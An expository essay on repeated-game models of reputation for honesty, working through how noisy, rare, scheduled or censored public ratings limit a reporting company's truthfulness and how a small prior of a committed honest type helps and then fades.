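# Sustaining a reputation for honesty under noisy and infrequent public ratings

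## What is a reputation for honesty, and when is it sustained?

A party has a reputation for honesty when people expect its next statement to be true because of what it has said and done before. Sellers, newspapers, auditors and financial advisers all depend partly on such expectations. Economists have used game theory to study them since the early 1980s, asking mainly when the prospect of losing people's trust keeps a party from deceiving them for immediate gain. The answer depends heavily on what the public can see. Hardly anyone can check a seller's whole past, so people look at a star rating, a letter grade or a count of complaints, any of which may be wrong, crude, out of date or incomplete.

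The *rated party* is the long-lived player whose honesty is being judged. The *audience* looks at the rating and then decides whether to trust that party. The *rater* observes the party's conduct and issues the public rating. Sometimes the audience is also the rater, as when buyers leave reviews.

### The reporting game

In a simple model, a company publishes a report on one of its own products every period, each time for a new client. The company can write the report truthfully or shade it by leaving out failed tests and rounding up good ones. Before finding out which it has done, the client has to decide whether to rely on the report or fall back on a safer, plainer choice. This is the "product-choice game" from Mailath and Samuelson's (2013) survey, *Reputations in Repeated Games*, with the labels changed. In the survey, a firm chooses high or low effort while a customer chooses a customised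 or a standardised product. The payoffs are also from the survey, with the company's first and the client's second.

| | Client relies | Client does not rely |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports truthfully | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Company shades the report | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Shading the report gains the company 1 whatever the client does. The company gets 3 instead of 2 if the client relies on the report, and 1 instead of 0 if the client doesn't. If the report is truthful with probability x, the client's average payoff is 3x from relying and 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x from not relying, so the client relies only if x is at least 1/2.

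If the two meet only once, the company shades its report, the client expects this, and they end up with payoffs of (1, 1), although both would prefer (2, 3). Nobody is fooled, but the company has no way to make a truthful report believable.

If the company could bind itself in advance, publicly and irrevocably, to truthful reports, clients would rely on them and the company would earn 2. This is its *commitment payoff*, also called the Stackelberg payoff, and it is the benchmark in most results about reputation.

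A company that could commit to a random mixture of true and false reports would do even better. It could promise the truth in just over half of its reports, without revealing which ones. Clients would still rely on them, and the company would collect 3 instead of 2 almost half the time, for an average approaching 2.5. Mailath and Samuelson distinguish the pure payoff from the mixed one, and "commitment payoff" without qualification means the pure one, which is 2 here. The mixed payoff should worry anyone who hopes that wanting to be believed amounts to wanting to be honest, because the most profitable reputation in this game is for telling the truth just often enough that clients still rely on the reports.

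### What repetition adds

The company now publishes indefinitely. Its *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives the next period relative to this one. The company maximizes its discounted average payoff, which is (1 − δ) times the sum of δᵗuₜ over all periods t, where uₜ is its payoff in period t. The factor 1 − δ makes a steady payoff of 2 worth exactly 2. A high δ means the company is patient. It can also mean the company is likely to stay in business, as in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2022), which interprets δ as the probability that the game continues after each period. Each client comes once and cares only about their own period.

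Suppose that every client can see exactly what the company did in the past, and that clients rely on its reports until it shades one, then never again. Staying truthful is then worth 2. Shading brings 3 now and 1 in every later period, for an average of 3(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 − 2δ, where δ is the weight the company gives next period relative to this one. The company will therefore stay truthful if δ is at least 1/2.

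Real clients rarely see exactly what the company did. They see a *public signal*, such as a good or bad review, which depends only partly on the company's conduct. In the simplest case, the signal is good with probability p after a truthful report and with a lower probability q after a shaded one. Clients can then mistake an honest company for a dishonest one, or vice versa, and the threshold of 1/2 no longer applies.

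### Two meanings of reputation

We would naturally say that the company in the example has a reputation and takes care not to lose it. Mailath and Samuelson call this the interpretive approach. The analyst picks an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own) where clients punish lapses, and then describes it using the word "reputation", which adds nothing to the mathematics. Nobody in the example has any doubts about the company's character. Every client knows that it would shade if shading were profitable, and relies on it because later clients' reactions would make shading unprofitable.

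But the same game also has other equilibria. In one, clients never rely on a report, whatever the company's record, so the company has no reason to write truthful ones and the clients are right not to rely on them. If the company is patient enough and clients can see everything it has done, every average payoff from 1 to 2 occurs in some equilibrium. Even in the good equilibria, the structure of the game gives a client no more reason for confidence after a hundred truthful reports than after none, because the remaining game is always identical to the original.

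In its other meaning, a reputation is the audience's belief about a company's hidden type. The company may be a *normal type*, which is honest only when that serves its interests, or a *commitment type*, which follows a fixed rule, here "always report truthfully", whatever the consequences. Its reputation is the probability the audience assigns to the commitment type, which is how Pei defines the word. Mailath and Samuelson call this the adverse selection approach and build their survey on it.

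Suppose clients start with a probability of 1/10 that the company is the committed kind, and assume that a normal company shades. If p is 2/3 and q is 1/3, a good signal is twice as likely from the committed company as from a normal one, so each good signal doubles the odds, which start at 1 to 9. After three good signals the odds are 8 to 9, a probability of 47 per cent, and clients still do not rely on the reports. After a fourth the odds are 16 to 9, or 64 per cent, and they begin to rely on them. A bad signal halves the odds, which cancels one good signal.

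A normal company that sees clients reason this way has a motive to imitate the committed one for a while, and sensible clients will allow for that. A client's trust in the next report is therefore the chance that the company is committed plus the chance that it is normal but finds the truth worth telling this time. The approach is powerful because it can rule out equilibria. Even a small initial chance that the company is committed can guarantee a patient company nearly its commitment payoff in every equilibrium, although noisy signals tend to weaken the belief on which that guarantee depends.

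Ratings serve a different purpose under each account. If reputation depends on punishing lapses, later clients learn from ratings when to withdraw their trust, and they may agree to forgive a lapse and start afresh. If reputation is a belief about the company's type, ratings are evidence about that type, and one proven lie permanently rules out that the company is the type that always tells the truth.

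### Four defects of ratings

Whichever meaning one prefers, the audience learns about the past through a *rating system*. In *Sustainable reputations with rating systems*, Ekmekci (2011) defines a rating system as a set of possible announcements and a rule for choosing one based on the observed signals. He has in mind markets like eBay, where a central mechanism receives all the past signals but buyers cannot see them. Information can be lost before it reaches the mechanism, or the mechanism can discard it.

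A rating is *noisy* if it can be bad after honest conduct and good after dishonest conduct. For example, in Mailath and Samuelson's version of the game with p = 2/3 and q = 1/3, a truthful company gets a bad rating one time in three, and a company that shades the truth gets a good rating equally often.

A rating is *coarse* if different histories receive the same grade. Pei's examples are eBay and the freelance market eLance, which disclosed how many positive and negative ratings a seller had received over the last six months but not when each one arrived. A seller who cheated three buyers in the first of those months and then reformed looked the same as one who had cheated three buyers in the last week. Unlike the other defects, coarseness is usually a choice by the operator, who holds a more detailed record but publishes a summary.

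Ratings are *infrequent* if they cover only some periods; φ is the probability that a given period is rated. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) gives an example in a model where people decide whether to help others based on the others' standing. Observers see what a helper did only with some probability, and otherwise that person's standing stays the same, so a good reputation survives conduct that nobody saw. The paper also models a related case, in which a person's standing is sometimes unavailable and everyone treats that person as unknown. This differs from the problem of an outdated rating because the audience can see that the information is missing.

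The last defect is *censoring*, which means that honest and dishonest conduct go unrecorded at different rates. In *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026), a sender sometimes has a low-quality unit and either admits it or lies. Every admission enters the score, but a lie enters only if an audit, inspection or mystery shopper catches it. An undetected lie looks the same as a period with no bad unit. If the sender admits half of the bad units and lies about the rest, and inspectors catch one lie in five, then every ten bad units produce five admissions and one detected lie. Someone who takes this record at face value would estimate that the sender admits five in six bad units, or about 83 per cent, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

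Ordinary noise averages out as the record grows, and random gaps only slow learning. But censoring, where some lies go undetected, biases the score in one direction, so a longer record makes the audience more confident in the wrong number. *Dynamic Persuasion* also considers receivers who correct for this bias. The more often a sender lies, the lower the score settles, so a receiver who knows what share of lies gets caught can infer the true rate of lying from the settled score, provided that rate is steady. That share is hard to know because estimating it requires counting undetected lies.

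### Three senses of "sustained"

Researchers measure whether a reputation lasts in different ways. Some look at whether the rated party's *payoff* is close to its commitment payoff, counted from the start of the game or, in a stricter version, from any point the game might reach. Others look at whether the audience's *belief* stays favourable. Pei looks at *conduct*, and calls a reputation sustainable if the party takes the honest action in nearly all periods, with later periods discounted in the usual way. He argues that this measure is better suited to questions about consumers' welfare, and it is also the most direct measure of whether ratings keep anybody honest.

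A high payoff does not imply honest conduct. Li and Pei (2020), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, work out how rarely a very patient party can take the honest action in equilibrium when clients see its whole past perfectly and think it might be the committed type. Clients must be willing to act as they do, and the company must average at least the 2 that it could get by imitating the committed type. In the reporting game, the company meets both constraints with the least honesty by alternating between two kinds of period. In some periods it tells the truth exactly half the time, which makes clients just willing to rely, and it averages 2.5. In the others it shades, clients don't rely, and it gets 1. To average 2, it needs the first kind in two-thirds of periods. It tells the truth in half of those, or one-third of all periods.

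So there are equilibria in which the company earns its full commitment payoff even though it shades two reports in three. Clients' average payoff is then about 1.33, compared with 3 if every report were truthful. Li and Pei also show that every frequency of truthful reports between one-third and one can arise in some equilibrium, so one-third is the worst case rather than a forecast. Monitoring is already perfect in this model, so better ratings alone would not rule out this worst case.

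What clients believe about a sender can also differ from how it behaves. The censored record gives the sender an unearned reputation for 83 per cent honesty. The company that stays truthful for fear of losing its clients is honest in every period, although nobody thinks it is the committed type. And clients may stop relying on a truthful company after a run of unlucky signals, which leaves it with a payoff of 0.

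A patient company can earn a high total payoff, as valued on its first day, even if the audience eventually sees through it, because discounting shrinks whatever happens in the distant future. Mailath and Samuelson ask why anyone should care about events so remote that they barely affect that total. Part of their answer is that an outside analyst often doesn't know how old a relationship is and may already be looking at its late stage. They also point to a social planner who cares about all the clients, including those who arrive long after the company has made most of its money.

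## How do noise and rare ratings each limit honesty?

Suppose everyone knows that the company in the reporting game is the normal type, so only the threat of losing clients' trust can keep it truthful. Even a small chance that it was committed to honesty would change the results. If clients saw its conduct perfectly, a company with δ of at least 1/2 could stay truthful forever and earn 2. Here, clients see only a good or bad rating each period, which is good with probability p after a truthful report and q after a shaded one.

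Before each period, clients also see the result of a public coin toss, a device economists call public randomisation. The coin can be biased, so clients can respond to a bad rating by all withdrawing their trust together, with any probability they like. This makes the algebra exact, because a punishment can be as mild as the situation requires.

### The cost of bad luck

Let V be the company's highest average payoff in any equilibrium where behaviour depends only on the public record. Let G be its average payoff from the next period onwards after a good rating, and B the same after a bad one.

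Shading gains the company 1 today, which has weight 1 − δ in its average payoff. It also lowers the chance of a good rating by p − q, which costs δ(p − q)(G − B). The company therefore tells the truth only if

G − B ≥ (1 − δ) / (δ(p − q)).

A truthful company whose client relies on it gets 2 today. Tomorrow it gets G, less the drop G − B if the rating turns out bad, which happens with probability 1 − p. So

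V = 2(1 − δ) + δ[G − (1 − p)(G − B)].

G cannot exceed V, because V is the best payoff available from any point in the game. Putting G = V and the smallest drop that deters shading into the equation gives

V = 2(1 − δ) + δV − (1 − δ)(1 − p)/(p − q).

Subtracting δV from both sides and dividing by 1 − δ leaves the ceiling:

**V = 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q).**

A company can't exceed this limit by mixing true and false reports. A company that mixes must be indifferent between the two, so its payoff equals what it would get from telling the truth. It therefore can't earn the payoff of nearly 2.5 that it could get by committing to a random mixture.

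The ceiling does not depend on the discount factor, so patience cannot raise it. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the loss is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and the ceiling is 1.75. When δ is 0.9, clients can deter shading by withdrawing their trust for good with probability 0.37 after each bad rating. An honest company gets a bad rating one time in ten, so it loses its clients with probability 0.037 per period and keeps them for 27 periods on average. When δ is 0.99, clients need to withdraw with probability only 0.034 after each bad rating, and an honest company keeps them for 297 periods on average. But the more patient company also cares more about what happens after that, and the two effects cancel exactly.

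In this equilibrium, clients who leave the company know that it was honest, because it always tells the truth while they trust it. They leave because it would have shaded its reports if bad ratings had no consequences. Once they have left, it does shade them. The ceiling would be the same if clients left for a fixed time and then returned, as long as this reduced the company's payoff by the same amount. Either way, the company gets 2 in periods when it is trusted and 1 in the others, so an average of 1.75 means that it is trusted and truthful in three-quarters of periods, with later periods discounted in the usual way.

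### How patient the company must be

Clients can't punish the company without limit. It can always shade its reports and get at least 1 per period, so B cannot be below 1, and the drop G − B cannot exceed V − 1. From the formula for the ceiling, V − 1 = (2p − q − 1)/(p − q). Deterrence therefore requires

(1 − δ)/(δ(p − q)) ≤ (2p − q − 1)/(p − q),

which simplifies to **δ ≥ 1/(2p − q)**. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, this is 1/1.3, or about 0.77. At exactly that value every bad rating must end the relationship. Below it the company never tells the truth in any equilibrium based on the public record, because even the harshest punishment is too weak. With perfect ratings, where p = 1 and q = 0, the formulas give back the familiar ceiling of 2 and threshold of 1/2.

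When p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, ratings still carry information, since a good one is more likely after a truthful report. But 2p − q = 1, so no discount factor δ below 1 is high enough to sustain honesty. The loss from bad luck is 0.2/0.2 = 1, which cancels the entire gain from being trusted. The same happens with p = 2/3 and q = 1/3, where Mailath and Samuelson report that low effort in every period, the equivalent of permanent shading, is the only equilibrium outcome whatever the discount factor.

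The ceiling depends on p and q only through the ratio R = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is the probability of a bad rating after a shaded report divided by the probability of one after a truthful report. The ceiling is 2 − 1/(R − 1), and honesty is possible only if R is above 2. In the first example, R is 0.5/0.1 = 5. In the other two, R is exactly 2, so honesty is impossible.

This makes some apparently poor raters very useful. A rater who gives a bad rating to 5 per cent of shaded reports and to one truthful report in a thousand misses 95 per cent of the lies, yet R is 50 and the ceiling is about 1.98, although δ must be at least 1/1.048, or about 0.95. If a rater never accused an honest company, the ceiling would be 2 however many lies the rater missed, provided that some were caught and the company was patient enough. Patience and harsher punishment can therefore make up for missed lies, but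 harsher punishment increases the loss from each false accusation.

### Ratings that come rarely and without warning

Suppose the rater covers each period with probability φ, and the company can't tell in advance which periods it will cover. Clients treat an unrated period as if it had earned a good rating. They lose nothing by doing so, because a missing rating is equally likely after either kind of report.

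A bad rating now follows a truthful report with probability φ(1 − p) and a shaded one with probability φ(1 − q). Both have shrunk by the same factor, so R is unchanged and so is the ceiling. For the patience required, replace p with 1 − φ(1 − p) and q with 1 − φ(1 − q). Then 2p − q becomes 1 + φ(2p − q − 1), and the company needs

**δ ≥ 1/(1 + φ(2p − q − 1)).**

The table shows this calculation for p = 0.9 and q = 0.5. In the last two columns, δ represents the probability that the company is still in business next period, so its expected lifetime is 1/(1 − δ) periods, including the current one.

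| Chance that a period is rated (φ) | Ceiling | Lowest δ | Expected periods in business | Expected ratings in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.769 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.971 | 34 | 3.4 |
| 0.02 | 1.75 | 0.994 | 168 | 3.4 |

In this model, false accusations lower what the company and its clients can achieve, while rare ratings only raise the patience they need to achieve it. This is because, as the last column shows, the company has to expect somewhat more than three ratings over its remaining life to stay honest, and it matters little whether these take four periods or 168 to arrive. A company that might be sold or go bankrupt within thirty periods would be honest if it were rated every period, but dishonest if it were rated only one period in ten.

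Clients also have to punish more severely when ratings are rare. With δ at 0.99, they withdraw their trust after a bad rating 3.4 per cent of the time if every period is rated, and about 34 per cent of the time if only one period in ten is rated. A market that always forgives a single bad rating may work well when ratings are frequent but fail when they are rare.

More frequent ratings don't hurt if each rating is as accurate as before, but they can make honesty impossible if accuracy falls. Suppose a rater with a fixed budget moves from monthly to weekly ratings, and each rating becomes less accurate, so that p falls from 0.9 to 0.7 while q stays at 0.5. R then falls from 5 to 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7, and honesty becomes impossible at any discount factor, even though clients might learn a good deal from several weekly ratings together. Publishing ratings in batches can sometimes avoid this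 loss. Fudenberg and Levine (2005), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, study the problem for one long-run player and one short-run player as periods become very short. They compare different assumptions about how the signals change with the length of a period, and give a criterion for when an efficient equilibrium exists.

### Ratings on known dates

The results for rare ratings depend on the ratings being unpredictable. Suppose instead that the rater rates every tenth period on a published schedule, and that each rating reflects only that period's report.

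What the company does in the nine periods between ratings has no effect on what happens later, so it shades its reports. Clients know this and don't rely on them, and each side gets a payoff of 1. In the rated period the company can still be truthful, because a bad rating may make clients stop trusting it in the next rated period. That is ten periods away, so the condition on patience becomes δ¹⁰ ≥ 1/(2p − q). With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, δ must be at least 0.974.

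This is almost the same patience that surprise ratings require at φ = 0.1, but the company gains far less from it. With surprise ratings, the gain over permanent distrust was 0.75 per period. Here it arises only in every tenth period, so even a very patient company averages about 1.075 per period. The rater does the same amount of work under both schemes, but the company is truthful in about 7.5 per cent of periods under this one and 75 per cent under surprise ratings.

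The outcome is even worse if the company learns the rating dates and clients don't. The company then shades every report it knows will go unrated, so clients, who can't tell which reports will be rated, should expect the truth with probability at most φ. Clients rely on a report only if it is truthful with probability at least 1/2. If φ is 0.1, they never rely on one, so the company has no trust to lose and no reason to be truthful even in rated periods. When ratings are this rare, a leaked schedule does more harm than a published one, because a published schedule at least lets clients trust the reports that will be rated.

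A known date does no such harm if the rating can cover earlier reports. If an auditor comes every December and opens a few of the year's reports at random, the company can't know in March which ones the auditor will choose, so lying is risky in every month. The punishment comes later than it would under immediate surprise ratings, so the company must be more patient for the threat to keep it honest.

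### The general theory

The calculation for the reporting game is a simple case of a general method used in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990). Players who appear only once don't care about the future, so in equilibrium they must play a best response in the period when they appear. An equilibrium of the reporting game therefore can't require clients to rely on a report they expect to be false, even if doing so would help sustain honesty later.

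*Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1994) gives an algorithm for finding the payoffs that long-run players can reach as their discount factor δ approaches 1, when others may not see their actions. An earlier working paper, *Equilibrium Payoffs with Long-Run and Short-Run Players and Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989), sets out such an algorithm in detail. It assumes finitely many actions and public outcomes, a common discount factor for the long-run players, and strategies that depend only on the public history. For each direction in the space of long-run players' payoffs, the algorithm finds the furthest point they can reach if their later payoffs may not lie any further in that direction. The payoffs that stay within these limits in every direction form a set that contains every equilibrium payoff at any discount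 factor.

The company is the only long-run player in the reporting game, so the only directions are up and down. In the upward direction, the condition on later payoffs is the one used above, that G cannot exceed V. When 2p − q is greater than 1, the set is the interval from 1 to the ceiling.

The converse, that patient players can get arbitrarily close to every payoff in the set, requires the set to have as many dimensions as there are long-run players. With one long-run player, the set must be an interval of positive length. If 2p − q is 1 or less, the interval shrinks to the single payoff 1 and the condition fails. Fudenberg et al. (2007), in *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient*, call this condition full dimension and extend the method to cases where it fails, but that extension isn't needed here because the upper limit already rules out payoffs above 1.

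The working paper also shows that noise causes a loss in games other than the reporting game. The result covers games where each long-run player's conduct affects only that player's own signal, the signals can tell the player's actions apart, and every signal can follow every action. If a player's best payoff under observed actions requires resisting a temptation, as truthfulness does here, then the player earns strictly less when actions are hidden. In one example, a long-run player can earn 2 if opponents see the actions. If the signal is wrong with some small probability, the player earns less than 2 at any level of patience, and the shortfall disappears only as that probability approaches zero.

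In the same example, the loss would disappear if the opponent were also long-lived. When both players are long-lived, a punishment after a bad signal can transfer value from one to the other without destroying it. A client who comes only once can't receive a transfer later. When clients stop relying on an honest company, the company loses 1 per period, and each client gets 1 instead of 3.

Fudenberg and Levine's limit concerns very patient players with a fixed quality of monitoring. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, let patience and monitoring vary together. They assume finitely many actions and signals, and that the set of possible signals is the same whatever the players do, which excludes perfect monitoring. For any Nash equilibrium, with public or private signals, they prove that

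gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs ),

with all three quantities averaged over the course of the game. Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the distribution of signals. For each signal, take the difference between its probabilities with and without the deviation, square it, and divide by its probability without the deviation. Then add up the results. Shading a report that should have been truthful has a detectability of (p − q)²/(p(1 − p)), which is 1.78 when p = 0.9 and q = 0.5.

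The proof explains the variance term. To deter a deviation, a player's future payoff has to vary with the signals. That variation must eventually appear in what the player actually receives, and discounting means it can't be put off for long. Noisy ratings therefore can't support unbroken trust, because a company that was trusted in every period would have a payoff that never varied. The right-hand side would then be zero, and the company would gain by shading.

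The proof requires only that the player in question responds optimally to the others, so the bound should also hold for a company facing one-time clients. If the company alternates between trusted honesty and distrusted shading, the inequality implies that distrust must take up at least (1 − δ)/(1.78δ) of the time. This is about 6 per cent at δ = 0.9 and 0.6 per cent at δ = 0.99. The true figure at the ceiling is 25 per cent in both cases, so the general bound is correct but far too low for this game. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, the bound allows a patient company to be honest nearly all the time, although the company can't be honest at all.

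The gap arises because the clients are one-time players. Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse. If detectability is large relative to 1 − δ, patient players can sustain nearly any outcome that is better for them than the one-shot equilibrium. But the converse assumes that each player's conduct has its own independent public signal, that no signal is too rare relative to 1 − δ, and that all players are patient, which one-time clients are not.

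Sugaya and Wolitzky's ratio of detectability to 1 − δ is still a good guide to the effect of rare ratings. If each period is rated with probability φ, detectability is multiplied by φ. At the lowest workable values of δ in the table, the ratio is 7.7 when every period is rated, 6.1 when φ is 0.1 and 6.0 when φ is 0.02. They measure patience against the arrival of information rather than calendar time, which fits the finding that the company must expect a little over three ratings, however long they take.

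The ceiling depends on the company and its clients receiving the same information. In *Dynamic mediation and moral hazard* (2025), a firm mediates between a long-lived worker and a series of clients, and can message the worker privately. It sometimes secretly lets the worker shirk on a job that a client has accepted, but this is unlikely enough that clients still accept. In the reporting game with p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, a rater could similarly give the company secret permission to shade a random half of its reports, and punish bad ratings only when it had asked for the truth. Clients would be just willing to rely on the reports. Trust would become possible for any δ of at least 5/6, and the company could average 2, compared with 1 under public ratings alone.

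## Why does a small chance of real honesty help, and why does the help fade?

The ceiling of 1.75 and the finding that honesty is impossible when p = 0.8 and q = 0.6 both depend on clients being certain that the company is the normal type. Suppose clients instead allow a 1 per cent chance that it is the commitment type, which always reports truthfully. The company knows it is normal, but it can publish the same truthful reports that a committed company would.

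If clients see the company's conduct perfectly, even a 1 per cent chance that it is committed to honesty limits how long a truthful company can go without trust. A client who doesn't rely on a report must think it has at most an even chance of being truthful. If the report turns out to be truthful, the probability that the company is committed at least doubles, because a committed company always tells the truth. Six doublings raise that probability from 1 per cent to 64 per cent, and from then on clients rely on the reports. So a company that always tells the truth goes without trust in at most six periods and earns 2 in each of the others.

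In any equilibrium the company must earn at least this much, because otherwise it would switch to telling the truth. If it is patient, six bad periods matter very little to it, so it earns nearly 2 in every equilibrium, and permanent distrust is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine proved the general result in 1989 in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*.

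When ratings are noisy, a run of bad luck can make an honest company look dishonest, so the doubling argument no longer works. *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1992) showed that the result still holds. *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation* (Gossner, 2011) introduced a shorter method, which Mailath and Samuelson set out in full.

### Counting the distrustful periods

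Gossner's method measures how badly clients predict the ratings. If outcomes follow a distribution P and someone expects a distribution Q, the *relative entropy* of the two is

d(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over every possible outcome x. The logarithm shows how much likelier an outcome was than the person expected, and the formula averages this over what actually happens. The result is zero if the forecast is exactly right and positive otherwise.

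Suppose the company always tells the truth. Clients initially gave this a 1 per cent chance, so the probability Q they assign to any record of ratings, however long, is at least one-hundredth of its true probability P. The ratio P/Q is therefore at most 100, and the relative entropy for the whole record is at most ln 100, or about 4.61. For a general prior μ, the bound is −ln μ.

Measured by relative entropy, the error in predicting a whole record equals the sum of the expected errors in predicting each rating from the ones before it. So the clients' expected errors over the company's entire life add up to at most 4.61.

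A client who doesn't rely on a report expects a good rating with probability at most (p + q)/2. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5 this is 0.7, while the true probability is 0.9. The error in such a period is at least

0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.116.

Since the total can't exceed 4.61, the expected number of distrustful periods is at most 4.61/0.116, or about 40.

The company gets 2 when clients rely on its truthful report and 0 when they don't. No period has a weight above 1 − δ, so with forty distrustful periods its payoff is at least 2 − 2(1 − δ) × 40, which is about 1.2 when δ is 0.99 and 1.92 when δ is 0.999. This bound is slightly lower than necessary, because even if all forty distrustful periods came at the start, the payoff at δ = 0.99 would be 2 × 0.99⁴⁰, or about 1.34.

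The argument doesn't depend on what a normal company does in equilibrium or on which other types of company clients consider possible, so the guarantee holds in every equilibrium. The table applies the formula to several kinds of rating. "None" marks the cases where the formula gives less than 1, since the company can always get 1 by shading.

| Ratings | Most distrustful periods expected | Guarantee at δ = 0.99 | Guarantee at δ = 0.999 | Ceiling without the honest type |
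|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 6.6 | 1.87 | 1.99 | 2 |
| p = 0.9, q = 0.5 | 40 | 1.21 | 1.92 | 1.75 |
| p = 0.8, q = 0.6 | 179 | none | 1.64 | 1 |
| p = 0.9, q = 0.5, one period in ten rated | 396 | none | 1.21 | 1.75 |

The change is most striking in the third row, where threats alone couldn't support honesty, but a 1 per cent doubt guarantees a company with δ of 0.999 a payoff of 1.64. Ratings no longer have to pass a cut-off, because any difference between p and q will eventually distinguish a truthful company from a dishonest one.

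The last row shows the effect of rare ratings. Clients learn nothing from an unrated period, so their expected error per period falls to a tenth, and the bound on distrustful periods becomes ten times as large. The company now needs a δ of 0.999 to secure what it could before with 0.99.

A rater who is good at punishing lapses may still reveal little about a company's character. The rater who gives a bad rating to 5 per cent of shaded reports and one truthful report in a thousand allowed a ceiling of 1.98, but clients learn slowly from a rater who rarely gives bad ratings, and the bound on distrustful periods is about 214. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the rater gives honest companies bad ratings a hundred times as often, yet the bound is only 40.

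### Whether clients are fooled

The normal company can hardly profit by fooling people into believing it is committed. Clients initially thought it 99 per cent likely to be normal, so by the same inequality their total error in predicting a normal company's ratings is at most −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. In any period when they rely on a report that a normal company would certainly shade, they expect a good rating with probability at least 0.7 when the true probability is 0.5, an error of about 0.087. A normal company can therefore expect at most about 0.12 such periods in its whole life.

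Clients mostly rely on the company because they correctly expect even a normal company to be truthful about half the time or more. The 1 per cent chance that the company is really honest matters because it changes how a normal company behaves in the other 99 per cent of cases. That behaviour may still fall well short of honesty, as Li and Pei's worst case showed, because the guarantee is only about the company's payoff.

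Clients may also think the company could be a type that is truthful in exactly two-thirds of its reports. A patient normal company can then imitate that type instead and secure a payoff of nearly 2⅓. Building this reputation takes longer because the type is harder to distinguish from a company that clients shouldn't trust. With perfect observation and a 1 per cent prior, the bound on distrustful periods is 81 instead of 6.6. If clients allow for every such mixture of truthful and untruthful reports, the guaranteed payoff approaches the mixed commitment payoff of 2.5.

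### Where the guarantee breaks down

The ratings must continue even when clients are distrustful. Mailath and Samuelson illustrate this with a "purchase game", in which a customer decides whether to buy before the firm chooses its effort. A customer who doesn't buy doesn't see how the firm behaves. Even if customers think the firm may be committed to high effort, there is an equilibrium in which nobody ever buys and the firm earns nothing, because it never gets a chance to show them high effort. In the reporting game, the company publishes a report every period, and a rater can check it whether or not anyone relies on it. A new adviser with no clients may not get any ratings.

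Clients also have to know what the ratings mean. In *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring*, Deb and Ishii (2025) study clients who are unsure how signals depend on conduct, although the long-run player knows. They construct equilibria in which that player earns substantially less than its commitment payoff, even though clients think it may be committed. A similar failure occurs if the commitment strategy produces the same distribution of signals as another strategy that calls for a different response. In one example from *Marginal Reputation* (2024), attacking and not attacking are both reasonable responses to what opponents would see, so the 1992 bound guarantees nothing.

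A company's reputation for honesty can remain valuable even when clients receive outside evidence about its character. Mailath and Samuelson consider clients who see conduct perfectly and also receive a hint each period about the company's type, independent of its conduct. Enough hints would reveal a normal company for certain, but if each is right 60 per cent of the time, a very patient company can still secure about 1.77. If it tells the truth when clients expect it to shade, their belief that it is committed jumps, which can offset a long series of unfavourable hints. With hints that are right 70 per cent of the time, the guarantee falls to 1.02, barely more than the company gets by always shading.

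### Why clients eventually find out

The guarantee applies to payoffs counted from the company's first day. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) shows that the reputation of a normal company disappears in the long run. In every equilibrium, the clients' belief that such a company is committed goes to zero with probability one.

The theorem assumes that the company's type never changes. Every rating must be possible after any conduct, and clients must be able to tell different kinds of conduct apart given enough ratings. In the reporting game, this means that p and q differ and both lie strictly between 0 and 1. The clients' choices are public, so the company can work out what they believe. Clients must also have a single best response to the committed type, and a normal company facing that response must want to deviate. The reporting game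 meets this condition too, because clients rely on a company that is always truthful, and a normal company would then want to shade.

The proof is by contradiction. Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule have no predictable drift, and a probability can't leave the range from 0 to 1, so the clients' belief must eventually settle. Suppose it settles above zero. New ratings then no longer change it, which can happen only if clients expect the same ratings from a normal company as from a committed one. They must therefore expect a normal company to be truthful too, and they rely on its reports whatever the latest ratings were.

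But the company knows that a bad rating won't hurt it for a long time, so it shades its report. At δ = 0.99, it will certainly shade once it is confident that clients will ignore the next 530 or so ratings, because anything clients do after that is worth less to it today than the gain from shading. Clients can follow this reasoning, so they can't expect the company to be truthful, and the supposition was false.

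A company with a secure reputation has no reason to protect it, so it is occasionally dishonest. A single lapse doesn't reveal its dishonesty, because a bad rating could be bad luck, but the evidence from repeated lapses accumulates in its ratings.

Whether the help fades depends on the kind of noise, and false accusations do more lasting harm than missed lies. With perfect observation, the threat of losing all trust after one lie can keep a patient normal company truthful forever, so clients never learn its type. The same is possible with a rater who misses half of all lies but never accuses an honest company. Here p = 1 and q = 0.5, and if δ is at least 2/3, there is an equilibrium in which the company is always truthful and the clients' belief always stays at 1 per cent.

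The theorem also doesn't apply if the committed type tells the truth exactly half the time, because clients are then indifferent about relying on it. Cripps and colleagues show that a normal company can keep this less honest reputation forever if δ exceeds 1/(2(p − q)). Clients are slightly more likely to rely on the company after a good rating than after a bad one, by just enough to make the company indifferent between telling the truth and shading it.

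### Honesty after the belief has gone

Once clients are nearly sure that the company is normal, play approaches an equilibrium of the game without the honest type. How honest the company can be in that equilibrium depends on the ratings. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the threat of losing clients can still keep the company truthful in up to three-quarters of periods, although permanent shading is also an equilibrium. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, permanent shading is the only equilibrium. The chance of real honesty therefore matters most, and its loss does the most damage, where ratings are too poor for threats to work.

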